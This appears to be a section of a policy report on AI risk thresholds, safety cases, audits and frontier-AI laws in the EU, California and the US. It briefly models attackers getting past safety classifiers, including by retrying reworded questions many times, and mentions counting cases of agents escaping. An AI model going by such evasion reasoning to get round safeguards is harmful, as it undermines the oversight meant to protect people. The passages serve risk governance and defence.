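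OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra was at the Critical level for hacking and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a four-month assessment that began with one model would still be under way when the next came out. Its findings could still be useful if they concern things that change slowly, such as how the company trains and monitors its models, but findings about a particular model go out of date much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

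They recommend that every conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Simple thresholds would work well here. A safety case for releasing a model might assume that the model gives no more than 10 points of uplift without safeguards, that its classifiers remove at least 80% of that uplift, and that its weights are secure. Experts could take months to agree that these conditions keep the risk acceptable. An operator could then check the conditions every week, and the discovery of a new way around the classifiers would suspend the case without further debate. The experts would still need to choose the right conditions, but they would no longer have to work at the speed of a release schedule.

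### What the law requires

Legislators in Europe and America have mostly left companies to choose their own risk criteria. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the approach Koessler and colleagues recommend. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They explain how the thresholds guide their decisions to accept risk, and they add safety margins to allow for uncertainty and safeguard failures.

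The worked example shows the need for a separate margin in case safeguards underperform. If a model gives 10 points of uplift and classifiers remove only 60% of it instead of the expected 80%, 4 points remain instead of 2. The remaining risk doubles although the classifiers are only a quarter less effective than expected.

The Code's measure concerns acceptable risk, but most company frameworks in the institute's comparison used capability thresholds described in words. The exception was xAI, which set numerical limits in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits are easy to apply, but the institute found that they were not tied to any threat scenario or specific safeguards. A model that answered just under 5% of restricted questions would meet the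 first limit, but if each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. One aim is to produce evidence for later laws, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. Relying on disclosure makes sense when nobody knows the right threshold, but a company with a lax threshold could disclose it fully and still go ahead. New York and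 Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework uses "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the definition covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

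These two figures fall short of a risk threshold because they specify the severity of harm without its probability. They determine which scenarios a company has to consider, but not how much risk it may accept. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates over many smaller incidents. SaferAI's upper estimate for ransomware attacks on small companies was $1.7 billion a year, but each successful attack costs about $0.8 million, so none would qualify, whereas a computer worm that caused $10 billion of property damage at once would.

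Federal policy in 2026 has consisted mostly of voluntary commitments and proposals. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, but there is no shared standard for what counts as safe. Amodei's proposed legislation would make capability thresholds binding.

OpenAI has proposed that the United States lead the development of international technical standards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these could include common ways to measure capabilities and common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents. The standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as hoping that standards will create "shared definitions of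 high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help reviewers of safety cases, because each company now decides for itself what makes an argument strong.

A common severity scale for incidents would help provide data that risk models lack. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve risk estimates. If every developer reported incidents on the same scale, analysts could count how often agents escape or attackers get past safeguards, and would have to guess fewer of the numbers they use to derive a threshold. Operators could not use the scale itself to decide whether to release a model, since it applies only after something has gone wrong.
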